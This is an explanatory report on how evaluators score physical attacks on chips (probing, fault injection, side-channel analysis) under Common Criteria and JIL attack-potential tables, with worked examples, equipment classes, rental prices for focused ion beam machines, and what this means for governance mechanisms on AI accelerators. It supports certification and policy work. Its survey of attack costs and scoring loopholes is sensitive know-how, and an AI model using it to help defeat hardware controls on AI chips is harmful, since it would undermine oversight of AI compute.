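# Attack-potential ratings for physical attacks on chips, and their use for AI accelerators

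## What attack-potential ratings measure and who uses them

An attack-potential rating is a score for how hard it is to break a chip, with more points for attacks that take more effort. Evaluators add up points for the time an attack takes, the skill and equipment it demands, the number of sample chips it uses up, and the confidential design information it requires. Laboratories rate attacks when they test the chips in bank cards, passports and SIM cards, and certification authorities use the ratings when deciding whether a chip earns a security certificate. The rules come from the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and from a smartcard version of its rating table that European authorities and the card industry wrote together.

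Attack-potential ratings exist because no one can guarantee that a chip will resist every attack. The US National Research Council, in *Computers at Risk* (1991), called it impossible to guarantee any system against a "high-grade threat", meaning an adversary with the dedication and resources to organise an attack on an industrial scale. Designers can make attacks harder, so it is useful to know how much effort the easiest successful attack takes and whether that is enough for what the chip protects. A rating measures only the effort, and includes no estimate of how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

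### Three families of physical attack

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes the catalogue of attacks that a laboratory in the European certification scheme must consider at a minimum. The catalogue is in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) and includes both software and physical attacks. Most of the physical attacks belong to three families.

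An invasive attack opens the chip and reads or alters its internal structures. Attackers strip the package, then tap internal signals with fine needles, read memory cells directly, or cut and add wires. Their main tools are the microprobing station, the scanning electron microscope and the focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material at nanometre scale. Because invasive attacks target the hardware, they often work whatever software the chip runs, and software countermeasures do little against them.

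Fault injection causes a working chip to make an error at a moment useful to the attacker. The attacker pushes the supply voltage, clock or temperature out of its normal range, or hits the chip with a laser or an electromagnetic pulse. The chip may then skip an instruction, reverse the outcome of a security check, or output a wrong cryptographic result. Comparing wrong results with correct ones can reveal the key. Much of the effort goes into finding the right place, time and strength for the disturbance, because most disturbances do nothing useful or crash the chip.

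In a side-channel attack, the attacker only measures the chip's timing, power consumption or electromagnetic radiation. These vary slightly with the data being processed, so statistical analysis of many measurements can recover a secret key, usually without damaging the device. The basic tool is an oscilloscope. In stronger variants, the attacker first models how the chip leaks, using a copy whose secrets they already know. ENISA warns that chips protected against power analysis may still leak through their electromagnetic emissions.

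Attackers can also combine the families, for example by using a focused ion beam to disconnect a sensor and then injecting faults that the sensor would have detected. The rating therefore applies to the whole attack path, from first access to the chip to the compromised secret or function.

### Who does what in an evaluation

The developer, typically the chipmaker, starts the process by writing a security target, which states what the product protects and which requirements the developer claims it meets. The developer also supplies samples and design documents. An accredited evaluation laboratory then looks for vulnerabilities, attacks the product and proposes a score for each attack path. A certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

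A rating combines what the laboratory measures with what its experts forecast. Testing time is limited. ENISA puts it at about three person-months for a new chip at the highest level, and one to three for a product built on a chip that already has a certificate. A determined attacker could easily spend longer, so under the rules, the laboratory estimates how long the attack would take an attacker, regardless of how long its own testing took. In many cases it also estimates the effort of repeating the attack on a second unit instead of repeating it.

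According to Eurosmart (2019), an industry association, the laboratory rates the attack paths once it has used up the time set aside for testing, and then lists the potential vulnerabilities that remain. Eurosmart adds that the laboratory may skip the penetration test for an attack path if it can show by argument that the path has no weakness. The laboratory also checks that the product does what its design documents claim, by rerunning a sample of the developer's tests and adding some of its own. The Common Criteria's general methodology, *CEM:2022* (2022), requires the laboratory to document its own tests well enough for another evaluator to repeat them.

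The laboratory's report has to justify each value used in the score, and the developer, which benefits from a higher score, may challenge the calculation before certification. If they cannot agree, the certification body decides. Certification bodies also influence scores less directly, because the public document only outlines the attacks. ENISA refers readers to these bodies for detailed descriptions and for rated examples to calibrate against. Even an outsider who has read all the rules may therefore find it hard to tell whether a given laboratory applied them strictly.

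Agreement between countries matters for the same reason. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), on which ENISA's document is based, makes certification bodies responsible for keeping ratings consistent within and between national schemes. For instance, they must agree on when a new attack technique has become mature, because after that, ratings no longer include points for the time or expertise it took to develop.

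### The levels AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5

The Common Criteria define five levels of vulnerability analysis, labelled AVA_VAN. Each level sets how strong an attacker the product must resist and what evidence the laboratory receives. The following summary draws on *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), a specification from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body.

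| Level | Attack potential to resist | Evidence the laboratory receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | Security target, user guidance, the product, public information on vulnerabilities |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | The same, plus functional specification, design and security architecture |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | The same, plus a selected part of the implementation and the results of basic design tests |
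| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | The same, but with the full implementation |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | The same as for AVA_VAN.4 |

The analysis also becomes more thorough, from a survey of known vulnerabilities at AVA_VAN.1 to what the standard calls an advanced methodical analysis at AVA_VAN.5. The list of documents is the same at AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, but the assumed attacker is stronger at AVA_VAN.5.

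"High" can refer to an attack potential or to an assurance label in European law. ETSI maps AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 to the label "substantial" and AVA_VAN.3 and above to "high". A product can therefore carry the label "high" after an evaluation that assumed an attacker of only Enhanced-Basic potential. A requirement for tamper resistance should name the AVA_VAN level rather than the label.

A certificate at AVA_VAN.5 means that the laboratory, working within the security target, found no attack path that an attacker with High attack potential could exploit, not that no attack exists. FMV, the Swedish certification authority, explains that evaluators typically do not recognise vulnerabilities far above the claimed level as potential vulnerabilities, so above that level they need to report only those in the next category. For an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation, which assures resistance to Basic attackers,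 that category is Enhanced-Basic. Above High, the general methodology has one more category, "Beyond High", which has no upper limit. It includes both attacks that need slightly more resources than a High attacker has and attacks that need a hundred times as many.

Certificates can also become outdated as attackers refine and share techniques, which lowers the skill or equipment that the next attacker needs. ETSI cautions that a system expected to resist High attack potential at release may later resist only Basic. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), an unchanged product may need reassessment when the threat environment changes. If it fails, the certification body should withdraw the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope. The regulation also requires ENISA to publish the security target behind every certificate,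 which readers need to tell which functions the laboratory attacked.

### From IBM's attacker classes to a smartcard table

"Transaction Security System", a 1991 paper in the *IBM Systems Journal* by the IBM engineers Abraham, Dolan, Double and Stevens, sorted attackers into three classes before point-based ratings existed. Class I attackers are clever outsiders with limited knowledge of the system and only moderately sophisticated equipment. They tend to exploit an existing weakness rather than try to create one. Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders with specialised education, potential access to most of the system and often excellent tools. Class III attackers are funded organisations that can assemble teams with complementary skills, buy the most advanced analysis equipment and recruit Class II attackers.

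The scheme spread well beyond IBM, partly because *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) used it to organise a survey of attacks on smartcards and security processors. The paper's evidence also showed that an attacker's class does not reliably indicate what equipment they can use. Several hundred professionally equipped semiconductor laboratories existed worldwide, some at universities, and Class I attackers had gained access to that equipment through student projects. A focused ion beam workstation cost several million dollars, but attackers on a low budget could rent time on one. The attacker's class is therefore a poor guide to what a particular attack requires. An attack-potential rating instead measures the resources the attack needs, whoever supplies them.

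The Common Criteria apply this idea to every kind of IT product through a general rating table in their evaluation methodology. Historically, the countries that recognise one another's certificates developed and maintained both the criteria and the methodology. The foreword to the Common Criteria (2022) describes that edition as the first major revision since 2017.

Smartcard makers and laboratories wanted something more specific. In *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, Merle explains on behalf of the group that wrote it that smartcards are primarily security devices, that researchers use them intensively to develop new attacks and protections, that the state of the art moves extremely quickly, and that powerful attacks are not necessarily costly. The last reason is the strongest, because if a cheap attack can defeat a good card, a table calibrated on other products may give the wrong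 rating. The group also wanted results that buyers could compare across laboratories and countries.

It began as the International Security Certification Initiative, an informal group of hardware vendors, card vendors, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. It later became the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup, under the Joint Interpretation Library (JIL), the body of common interpretations that European certification authorities maintain. The people who set the scores are those who know the attacks best, but some of them sell the products being rated.

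The JIL rating differs most from the general table in that it scores an attack in two phases and adds the results. The identification phase covers developing the attack and showing once that it works. The exploitation phase covers repeating it on another unit using the instructions from the first phase. ENISA justifies the split on the grounds that people who rely on certificates need to know both what the first demonstration requires and what an attack requires once someone has published a script online.

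### What is in force now

The JIL rating has legal force in the European Union through EUCC, the European certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, which the Commission established in January 2024. The current text is version 2 of ENISA's document, dated February 2025, which follows JIL version 3.2.1 of February 2024. ENISA made minor changes from the previous version, 1.2, clarifying who may have access to the most closely held design information and adding a reference to newer guidance on products built on certified chips.

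The February 2025 text, version 2, is now binding, and its notice that it is not yet binding is out of date. The European Commission listed version 2 in its regulation of 8 December 2025, which entered into force on 29 December. It applies to certifications that start on or after that date, including reassessments, while those already under way may use the earlier version. ENISA's download page for the document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists version 2 as the applicable version and nothing newer.

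The legal basis of the EUCC scheme may change, because in January 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation to repeal and replace the Cybersecurity Act, on which the scheme is based (European Commission, *Impact Assessment Report*, 2026). The rating method is older than that Act, so a new legal basis would not by itself require a new method.

The technical domain that includes smartcards also covers trusted platform modules (the security chips in many PCs) and secure subsystems within larger chips. Payment terminals and hardware security modules, the hardened boxes in which banks keep keys, belong to a separate domain with its own attack-potential document. The draft European standard *prEN 50764:2026* (2026) draws on the EUCC smartcard documents to assess products under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

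Some practitioners think the JIL method is already applied too widely. GlobalPlatform, an industry body that certifies secure components, uses it to rate attacks, but O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, complains that people apply it "in places it was never intended to be used" because established alternatives are lacking. Smartcards often share secret keys, so the loss of one key can be catastrophic for a whole class of devices. Many larger chips each hold a unique key, receive regular software updates and face attackers who come in over a network. An AI accelerator is more like these larger chips than like a bank card, so the objection partly applies to it, though less so when the attacker has the chip on a workbench.

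### The owner as attacker

These ratings matter to AI policy because a governance mechanism, a function in or around an AI chip that reports, proves or limits how the chip is used, would sit in hardware owned by the party it constrains. For Anderson and Kuhn, the critical question about any tamper-resistant device is whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to it. Banks could tolerate a security module that a visiting engineer was able to defeat, because they kept it under observation in a computer room and controlled service visits. Pay-TV companies could not do this because, as Anderson describes it, the master key sat on the premises of a customer the operator did not trust with it. The owner of an AI accelerator is in the customer's position, with the chip in its own building for years and perhaps thousands more to practise on. Attack-potential ratings were developed for devices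 in hostile hands, and regulators can use them to specify how much resistance to demand. But the people who attacked pay-TV systems were mostly hobbyists and pirates, whereas the owner of a large accelerator cluster may be a wealthy company or a government, which would put it in IBM's Class III.

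## How an attack's points are added up and turned into a level

To score an attack with the JIL rating, the evaluation laboratory first describes the whole attack path. It then scores the identification and exploitation phases separately, using the same five factors for each: time, expertise, equipment, design knowledge and samples. The identification phase can also include points for special samples from the developer, such as open samples, which have protections switched off or can run test software. The laboratory adds the points from both phases, and the total falls into one of five bands, from "no rating" to High.

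### Describing the attack path

Most attacks on a chip take several steps, such as opening the package, disabling a sensor and then reading out a key. The laboratory must score the path as a whole, not score each step and add up the results. For expertise, knowledge and equipment, it normally counts only the most demanding item in each. ENISA explains in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), its companion document for payment terminals and other boxed equipment, that adding up the steps would count the same tools and expertise several times.

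A second layer of protection may therefore raise the score less than its designer hoped. If the attacker can defeat both layers with the same machine and expert, the second layer mostly adds time, sometimes only a little. Schröder's 2006 conference slides, *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards*, discuss an attack that combines fault injection with a forged command. The laboratory cannot simply add the times for the two steps, because an attacker can do parts of them in parallel.

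An attack path is complete only when the attacker reaches something the product protects, such as a key, not when they get past a protection along the way. The laboratory must also consider how an attacker would turn an experimental result into a useful attack. For example, if an experiment reveals some bits of a key, the laboratory must work out how the attacker would get the rest, perhaps by taking more measurements or trying every remaining value. It can skip some of these experiments if it is clear that the complete attack could realistically succeed.

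### Identification and exploitation

Identification points also cover any work to build test equipment. The identification phase produces a script, a step-by-step description of how to carry out the attack.

For exploitation, ENISA assumes that a different attacker repeats the attack using the script. For a fault attack, the script gives the exact time and place on the chip to inject the fault, so the new attacker does not have to search for them. An attack that first required someone who could reverse-engineer the chip may now require only someone who can measure time accurately. Design information that the first attacker needed adds no further points, because the script already includes the relevant details.

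ENISA calls this a worst-case assumption that is not always correct, particularly when rival criminal groups would have to share an attack that they use for profit. The assumption is more realistic if one organisation does both jobs, since a company or government that owns thousands of accelerators can hand the script from its research team to its technicians.

Time spent on exploitation earns more points than the same time spent on identification. Work that takes between a week and a month earns 3 points in identification and 6 in exploitation. A design that forces the attacker to spend weeks on every unit therefore scores higher than one that takes weeks to understand but is quick to break afterwards.

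The final score doesn't show this difference, because it adds the identification points to the exploitation points for just one repetition, however many units the attacker wants to break. Suppose one attack gets 13 points for identification and 10 for exploitation, and another gets 21 and 2. Both total 23, so both put the product at the same level. But the second attack might take several experts more than a month to develop, after which anyone with a laptop can repeat it in under an hour. That makes it much worse for someone who relies on thousands of units.

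### From a total to a level

A total of 0 to 15 points gives no rating, 16 to 20 gives Basic, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. Each level describes the attackers the product resists. If the easiest working attack scores 23, the product resists attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential, but an attacker with Moderate potential could break it.

A product passes AVA_VAN.5 only if every working attack path scores at least 31 points, so a single path at 30 fails it, however high the others score. The general methodology of the Common Criteria (2022) follows the same principle with its own thresholds. It also warns that several vulnerabilities that each suggest high resistance may together justify a lower rating, because one may make another easier to exploit.

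Under the Common Criteria methodology, the laboratory needs to calculate a score for a possible attack only when there is doubt about whether an attacker of the relevant strength could succeed. Most of the argument is therefore likely to be about attacks that score close to a threshold, where moving one factor by one category can decide whether the product passes.

### When an attack is "not practical"

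Some entries in the JIL table contain an asterisk instead of a number. An asterisk means that the attack path is of no practical use to an attacker, and a single one gives the path a High rating regardless of its other points. If a laboratory accepts an asterisk for a path, the product can therefore pass on that path even when its other points are very low.

Whether an attack is practical depends on how people use the product. In ENISA's example, a card holds only its own keys, and the system's operator deactivates them within days of a reported loss. An attack that takes a week to extract the keys is then not practical. If the card instead holds keys for the whole system, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. Where a general figure is necessary, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly how long operators keep a generation of cards, but it prefers to decide separately for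 each attack scenario.

The asterisk can apply to time, design knowledge, access to samples and samples with known secrets, but not to expertise or equipment. Across the two phases, the laboratory can award at most 13 points for expertise and 15 for equipment, a total of 28, which is three short of High. An attack therefore cannot get a High rating just because very few organisations have the people and machines to carry it out. It must also take time, use up samples or depend on protected information.

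### A worked example

Schröder works through a probing attack on a chip that has no countermeasures against probing. The attacker uncovers the metal lines inside the chip and taps the data on them. The points are as follows.

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Less than a month | 3 | Less than a week | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
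| Design knowledge | Knowledge of the commands | 2 | Nothing further | 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than ten | 0 | Fewer than ten | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Sum | | 13 | | 10 |

The total is 23. To justify it, the laboratory has to show the signal from one line and demonstrate that an attacker could reach the others the same way, but it does not have to extract a complete secret.

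The slides describe the result as resistance to a "low" attack potential, a level that no longer exists. Merle's slides, which accompany Schröder's, list the bands of the time as Low (16 to 24), Moderate (25 to 30) and High (31 or more). The current table splits the old Low band into Basic and Enhanced-Basic. The example's point values have not changed, so the attack still scores 23, which is now Enhanced-Basic. The chip could pass AVA_VAN.3 but not AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

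Schröder gives the same points on every factor to a fault attack that uses a microscope and a photographic flash on a chip without suitable sensors. The two attacks have little in common physically, but they score the same because the table records only broad categories of effort.

Countermeasures could raise the probing attack to 31 points. Schröder names two, an active shield over the circuits and more advanced routing of the lines. Suppose they force the attacker to use a high-end focused ion beam in both phases. The equipment then counts as bespoke, the category for very expensive or specially made tools, and earns 5 and 6 points instead of 3 and 4. The total rises to 27, or Moderate. If identification now takes more than a month and the second attacker must also be an expert, each change adds 2 points. That gives 17 points for identification and 14 for exploitation, a total of 31, which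 is just enough for the chip to pass on this path.

### How much the High band covers

Identification can score at most 32 points: 6 for time, 7 for expertise, 9 for design knowledge, 3 for samples and 7 for equipment. Exploitation can score at most 35: 10 for time, 6 for expertise, 5 for design knowledge, 6 for samples and 8 for equipment. The highest numerical total is therefore 67, not counting the extra points for special samples or for a package that is hard to remove. Few real attacks could come near that total, partly because ENISA considers it unusual for exploitation to require closely held design information. Without those 5 points, the maximum is 62.

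High covers 31 to 67 points, more than half the scale, and the JIL table does not divide it further. The shielded chip in the example passes even though the attack on it needs only one expert and one kind of bespoke machine in each phase. An attack near the top of the scale would need several kinds of experts, several kinds of bespoke machines, more than a hundred samples and months of work for every repetition. A chip whose easiest attack scores 31 gets the same AVA_VAN.5 label as one whose easiest attack scores 60.

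Even the maximum score sets no upper bound on the effort an attack requires, because the top categories are open-ended. An attack that takes five months gets the same time points as one that takes two years, unless the laboratory judges the longer one impractical. An attack that needs two different bespoke machines also gets the same equipment points as one that needs ten.

### When every unit holds the same key

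Some products store the same secret master key in every unit. If the identification phase reveals that key, the laboratory generally awards no exploitation points, because the script already contains the key and the attack does not have to be repeated. ENISA gives the example of a master key in a chip's permanent memory, which the attacker reads out and then decrypts or descrambles. Security engineers call this kind of result a class break, because an attack on one unit defeats every unit of the type.

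Under this rule, if the unprotected chip in the probing example carried a master key, the attack would score 13 instead of 23 and the chip would get no rating. The shielded version's score would drop from 31 to 17 and its rating from High to Basic, even though its circuits and the work needed to attack them would be the same.

Without points for special samples or packaging, identification alone can yield at most 32 points, so a design with a shared key could reach 31 only if nearly every factor were at its maximum. The first attack would have to require several kinds of experts, several kinds of bespoke machines and design information that only a few people at the developer can see. Giving each chip its own key is a much easier way to gain points, but it helps only if what the attacker learns from one chip does not also give them the keys to the others. If they could use a known method to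 extract each key in minutes, the design would still gain few exploitation points.

### The general table and the table for security boxes

The JIL table for smartcards is one of several. The general Common Criteria table has a single phase, so one time value covers both finding and carrying out the attack. Its "window of opportunity" factor combines the number of samples with how long the attacker needs access to the product and whether anyone might notice, rather than counting samples alone. The methodology describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to choose intermediate values when a factor is close to a boundary.

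The table for hardware devices with security boxes, which the European Commission lists alongside the smartcard document in its December 2025 regulation, has two phases like the JIL table. It keeps window of opportunity as a separate factor, since someone tampering with a payment terminal in a shop may have only minutes before staff notice. This factor adds no points if the attacker can work undisturbed, as the owner of an accelerator could in their own building. The table also separates real devices from test units, and multiplies the points for samples according to how many the attack needs. One of the multipliers is 1.5, which is why the bands include half points.

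The next table lines up the three sets of bands by the level a product can pass if its easiest working attack scores within the band.

| Strongest attacker resisted | Highest level the product can pass | General table | JIL table for smartcards | Table for security boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 0–9 | 0–15 | 0–13.5 |
| Basic | AVA_VAN.2 | 10–13 | 16–20 | 14–15.5 |
| Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 | 14–19 | 21–24 | 16–24.5 |
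| Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 | 20–24 | 25–30 | 25–34.5 |
| High | AVA_VAN.5 | 25 and above | 31 and above | 35 and above |

Band names in the general table refer to the attacker who can carry out the attack, whereas those in the JIL table refer to the attacker whom the product resists. In the general table, an attack with 20 to 24 points is "High", meaning that an attacker with High potential can succeed and the product fails AVA_VAN.5. The Common Criteria methodology gives the example of a product that claims AVA_VAN.5 but fails because of a 21-point attack. To pass, the product's easiest attack must be in the "Beyond High" band, which starts at 25 points. In the JIL table, a product can pass even if its easiest attack is in the "High" band.

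Totals from different tables cannot be compared. A score of 25 is enough for AVA_VAN.5 in the general table, but only for AVA_VAN.4 in the other two. There is also no fixed conversion between the totals, because the tables weight effort differently. In the general table, an attack that takes more than six months earns 19 points for time alone, while the JIL table allows at most 16 for time across both phases. The tables also classify tools differently. A high-end focused ion beam is bespoke equipment in the JIL table, but in the table for security boxes, ENISA lists focused ion beam systems as only specialised.

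In the general table, with unlimited access to the chip, the probing attack in the example would score 17 if it took no more than a month in total, which corresponds to AVA_VAN.3. If it took slightly longer, it would score 20, and the chip could pass AVA_VAN.4. In the table for security boxes, with one device in each phase, the same effort would score 24, which corresponds to AVA_VAN.3, if the first attacker could practise on a unit with test keys. It would score 26, which corresponds to AVA_VAN.4, if only a fully operational unit would do.

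Other industries have borrowed the numbers too. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes a method for cars that uses the general table's bands with coarser steps for time. Anyone who sets a requirement in points therefore has to name the table, and preferably its version. Within the smartcard scheme alone, the probing attack's 23 points have corresponded to two different levels.

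## Points for time, expertise and equipment

Time, expertise and equipment account for 21 of the 23 points in Schröder's probing attack. These are also the factors most likely to change after a laboratory has scored a chip, because tools get cheaper and researchers publish methods.

### Time

The JIL rating sorts time into intervals.

| Time the attack takes | Identification | Exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
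| Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| More than a month | 5 | 8 |
| More than four months (by exception) | 6 | 10 |
| Not practical | * | * |

Each time interval is several times longer than the one before, but most steps add only one or two points. Shortening the identification phase from twenty days to eight doesn't change the score, because both fall in the same interval, but shortening it from five weeks to three lowers the score by 2 points.

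GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), which applies the JIL points to chips for connected devices, explains how to count the hours. A day counts as eight hours of work for a person and twenty-four hours of running time for a script. Identification includes writing and testing the script and running it until it first succeeds. If success depends on luck, the laboratory counts the time needed for a 50% chance of success, so guessing a password is counted as half the time needed to try every possibility. These conventions are specific to GlobalPlatform's scheme and do not bind a laboratory working under EUCC.

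An attack is "not practical" if it takes so long that the stolen secret is no longer useful. ENISA's example is a lost card whose keys the operator revokes within days. GlobalPlatform adds the case of a key that protects a single internet session, which is of little use after the session ends except for reading recorded traffic. The operator can revoke the lost card's keys promptly because the cardholder reports the loss. The owner of an AI accelerator who attacks their own chip will not report it, so a developer could not rely on prompt revocation to justify a "not practical" rating.

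### Why laboratories extrapolate

A laboratory has three person-months to test a new chip, and that time has to cover every attack it tries. It can't finish a four-month attack in that time, so it runs part of the attack and calculates the rest.

The calculation requires knowing how the work grows. In optical probing, for example, the attacker points a laser at the back of a running chip and reads stored values from the reflected light. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) estimates that this attack would take 24 hours on a protected encryption circuit whose layout the attacker does not know, and that the time grows in proportion to the number of registers, the small storage cells that hold the values. A laboratory that had imaged a tenth of the registers could therefore multiply its time by ten. For side-channel attacks, ENISA describes a different method, in which the laboratory measures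 how much an open sample leaks with some countermeasures switched off, then estimates how many measurements the fully protected chip would require.

GlobalPlatform also lets the laboratory test a faster path that scores higher, instead of the lowest-scoring path. The rating must still describe the lowest-scoring path.

The step for more than four months has stricter conditions. The laboratory must have identified an attack path and have well-understood results showing how the time scales up to the product's actual security settings. ENISA does not accept intuition or lucky successes as evidence. Applying the step in both phases adds 3 points, enough to raise a path from 28 to 31, and so from Moderate to High. A developer whose chip is just short of High therefore has good reason to ask for it.

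When a developer disputes an extrapolation, the laboratory must run extra tests and inform the certification body. It accounts for this work separately so that the dispute does not use up time meant for other attacks. Extra tests can correct a wrong measurement, but someone may still later find a better method of analysis that needs far fewer measurements, and the attack would then take less time than the estimate behind the certificate.

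### Expertise

The expertise scale has four levels.

| Level | What the attacker can do | Identification | Exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layman | Nothing that requires particular expertise | 0 | 0 |
| Proficient | Follow an existing procedure and adjust settings as a manual describes | 2 | 2 |
| Expert | Invent or adapt attacks, or operate tools that a manual cannot teach | 5 | 4 |
| Multiple expert | Work as an expert in two or more clearly different fields | 7 | 6 |

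The largest gap is between proficient and expert. An expert has deep knowledge of the algorithms and hardware involved, and can either turn a newly published paper into a working attack or redesign a well-known but complex attack to get past a new countermeasure. A proficient attacker has basic knowledge and can change the parameters of someone else's procedure, but ENISA does not expect them to innovate.

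The skill needed to operate a machine can be enough to raise an attack's expertise rating. ENISA's example is the focused ion beam, which takes extensive expertise to operate even when the attack is simple and well documented. The operator may also need to know materials science or advanced imaging to interpret what appears on the screen. This matters most in the exploitation phase, because the second attacker cannot learn to operate an ion beam from a script. An attack that needs the machine for every unit therefore keeps its 4 expertise points in that phase.

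The "multiple expert" rating is for very specific cases in which an attack needs expertise in strictly different fields. ENISA's list of fields includes hardware manipulation, cryptography, reverse engineering, fault injection and side-channel analysis. The rating depends on the number of fields rather than the number of people, so ten side-channel specialists score the same as one.

The laboratory decides borderline cases. If a procedure is fully documented but very hard to carry out, the laboratory may still require an expert. If the exact procedure is undocumented but barely differs from an available one, a proficient attacker may be enough. A laboratory that has evaluated several similar chips will have tested procedures that outsiders lack, but ENISA requires it to rate the attack as if an outsider were performing it.

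### Equipment

ENISA uses the purchase price as the main guide to a tool's class.

| Class | Purchase price | Typical tools | Identification | Exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Standard | Up to €10,000 | PC, high-end graphics card, low-end oscilloscope, voltage-glitching station | 1 | 2 |
| Specialised | €10,000 to €200,000 | Microprobing station, high-end laser station, electromagnetic fault-injection station, low-end focused ion beam | 3 | 4 |
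| Bespoke | Over €200,000 | High-end focused ion beam, high-end electron microscope, chip reverse-engineering station | 5 | 6 |
| Multiple bespoke | Over €200,000 each | Different bespoke tools for separate steps | 7 | 8 |

The limits apply to the price of each machine or workstation, new or refurbished, not to the cost of the attack. Regardless of price, equipment can also be bespoke because it has to be specially made or because suppliers restrict who may have it.

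Usually only the most demanding tool counts towards the equipment rating, but there are exceptions for attacks whose steps need clearly different equipment. Two clearly different specialised test benches together count as bespoke. Benches for side-channel and fault attacks are usually too similar to count as bespoke, so needing both adds one point to the specialised rating. ENISA does, however, treat side-channel and fault attacks as separate fields of expertise.

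A laboratory can rate complex analysis software that no one sells either as bespoke equipment or by the time and expertise it took to write. In both cases, the software adds no points in the exploitation phase, because the second attacker receives the finished program.

ENISA also notes that an attack with bespoke equipment should rate at least Moderate, and the points usually produce that result anyway. For example, if both phases need a high-end focused ion beam, the equipment adds 11 points and the expert operators add 9. The total reaches 25, the minimum for Moderate, once identification takes more than a day and exploitation takes more than an hour.

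The rule can conflict with the total when the attacker needs the machine only once. The shielded chip with a shared master key, from the earlier example, scored 17 because exploitation added no points. That total means it resists only Basic attackers, but the attack uses a bespoke ion beam, so under the rule the rating should be at least Moderate. ENISA states the rule in one sentence and does not explain which result prevails. Anyone who relies on a rating for a design with shared keys should ask how the laboratory resolved this.

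### Rented and second-hand tools

An attacker does not have to buy a focused ion beam machine, as Anderson and Kuhn pointed out in the 1990s. Several American universities now publish hourly rates for theirs. According to Virginia Tech's *Instrument Rates* (2025), a commercial customer pays $102 an hour for a combined focused ion beam and electron microscope, plus $92 an hour if staff operate it. Forty hours with an operator would cost $7,760. The University of Utah's *Industry User Rates* (2026) lists $138 an hour for the machine and $144 for professional support, so forty hours would cost $11,280. Clemson University's *Billing Rates* for 2026–27 lists $175 an hour for industry, without an operator. In the University of Florida's *Equipment Rates*, the rate for outside users of one machine starts at $265.70 an hour and falls to $69 after eight hours.

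Renting a machine for a week can therefore cost about as much as the most expensive standard equipment, even if the machine's purchase price may be more than €200,000. However, these are general-purpose research instruments, and the rates do not show that any of them could rewire a particular chip. A university could also refuse the job.

The rules increasingly take equipment rental into account. The JIL document of May 2013 acknowledged that attackers can always rent equipment, but gave rented tools the same rating as purchased ones. By June 2020, version 3.1 allowed laboratories to reconsider a bespoke rating if the tool could be rented, and ENISA's current text keeps that wording. GlobalPlatform similarly advises that bespoke equipment might have to count as specialised if it can be rented.

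That judgement can decide whether a chip passes. The shielded chip with individual keys scored exactly 31, including 11 points for a high-end focused ion beam in both phases. If the laboratory decides that the machine is easy enough to rent to count as specialised, the total falls to 27 and the chip fails AVA_VAN.5. The expertise points stay the same even if the attacker hires an operator along with the machine, because ENISA counts the operator's skill as part of the attack.

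An optical probing attack can cost far less than buying the equipment. *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023) prices a setup at $1 million or more, but adds that renting the equipment or hiring a failure analyst costs much less. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* estimates a cost of $7,200 for its 24-hour attack, less than a hundredth of that purchase price. The equipment class can also depend on which variant of the setup the attacker needs. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) prices a setup for both of its laser techniques at about $1 million, which makes it bespoke, and one for only the simpler technique at about $100,000, which makes it specialised.

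The boundary between standard and specialised equipment is also unclear. *SoK* (2025), a survey of fault injection, estimates that electromagnetic equipment costs from $4,000 to more than $10,000, and laser equipment from $500 to more than $50,000. ENISA lists electromagnetic fault-injection workstations as specialised, although the cheapest equipment in the survey falls within the price range for standard equipment. The two ratings differ by 2 points in each phase, so a laboratory that succeeds with expensive equipment has to consider whether cheaper equipment would have worked on the same chip.

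Price differences of this kind also affect the ratings of attacks on the connections between chips. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes an attack that uses a signal analyser to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. Two suitable models rented for $6,500 and $8,000 a month, while a third cost $170,000 to buy. One month's rent for either of the first two is below the limit for standard equipment, but the third model's purchase price puts it near the top of the specialised class.

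Second-hand machines are harder to assess. ENISA believes chip manufacturers control most of the used market, which would make it hard for an unknown buyer to get a good machine. But independent dealers also sell them. GCE Market's *FEI MICRION 986+ IET/WDR For Sale* advertised a refurbished 2002 focused ion beam system, upgraded in 2012, as ready for 14-nanometre chips. The dealer marked it as sold. If the seller's description is right, a machine's age is a poor guide to which chips it can alter.

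### How the points decay

The points for each category of time, expertise and equipment have hardly changed since 2013. The only additions are a step for attacks that take more than four months and an extra point for needing several similar specialised benches. Scores fall because attacks move into lower categories.

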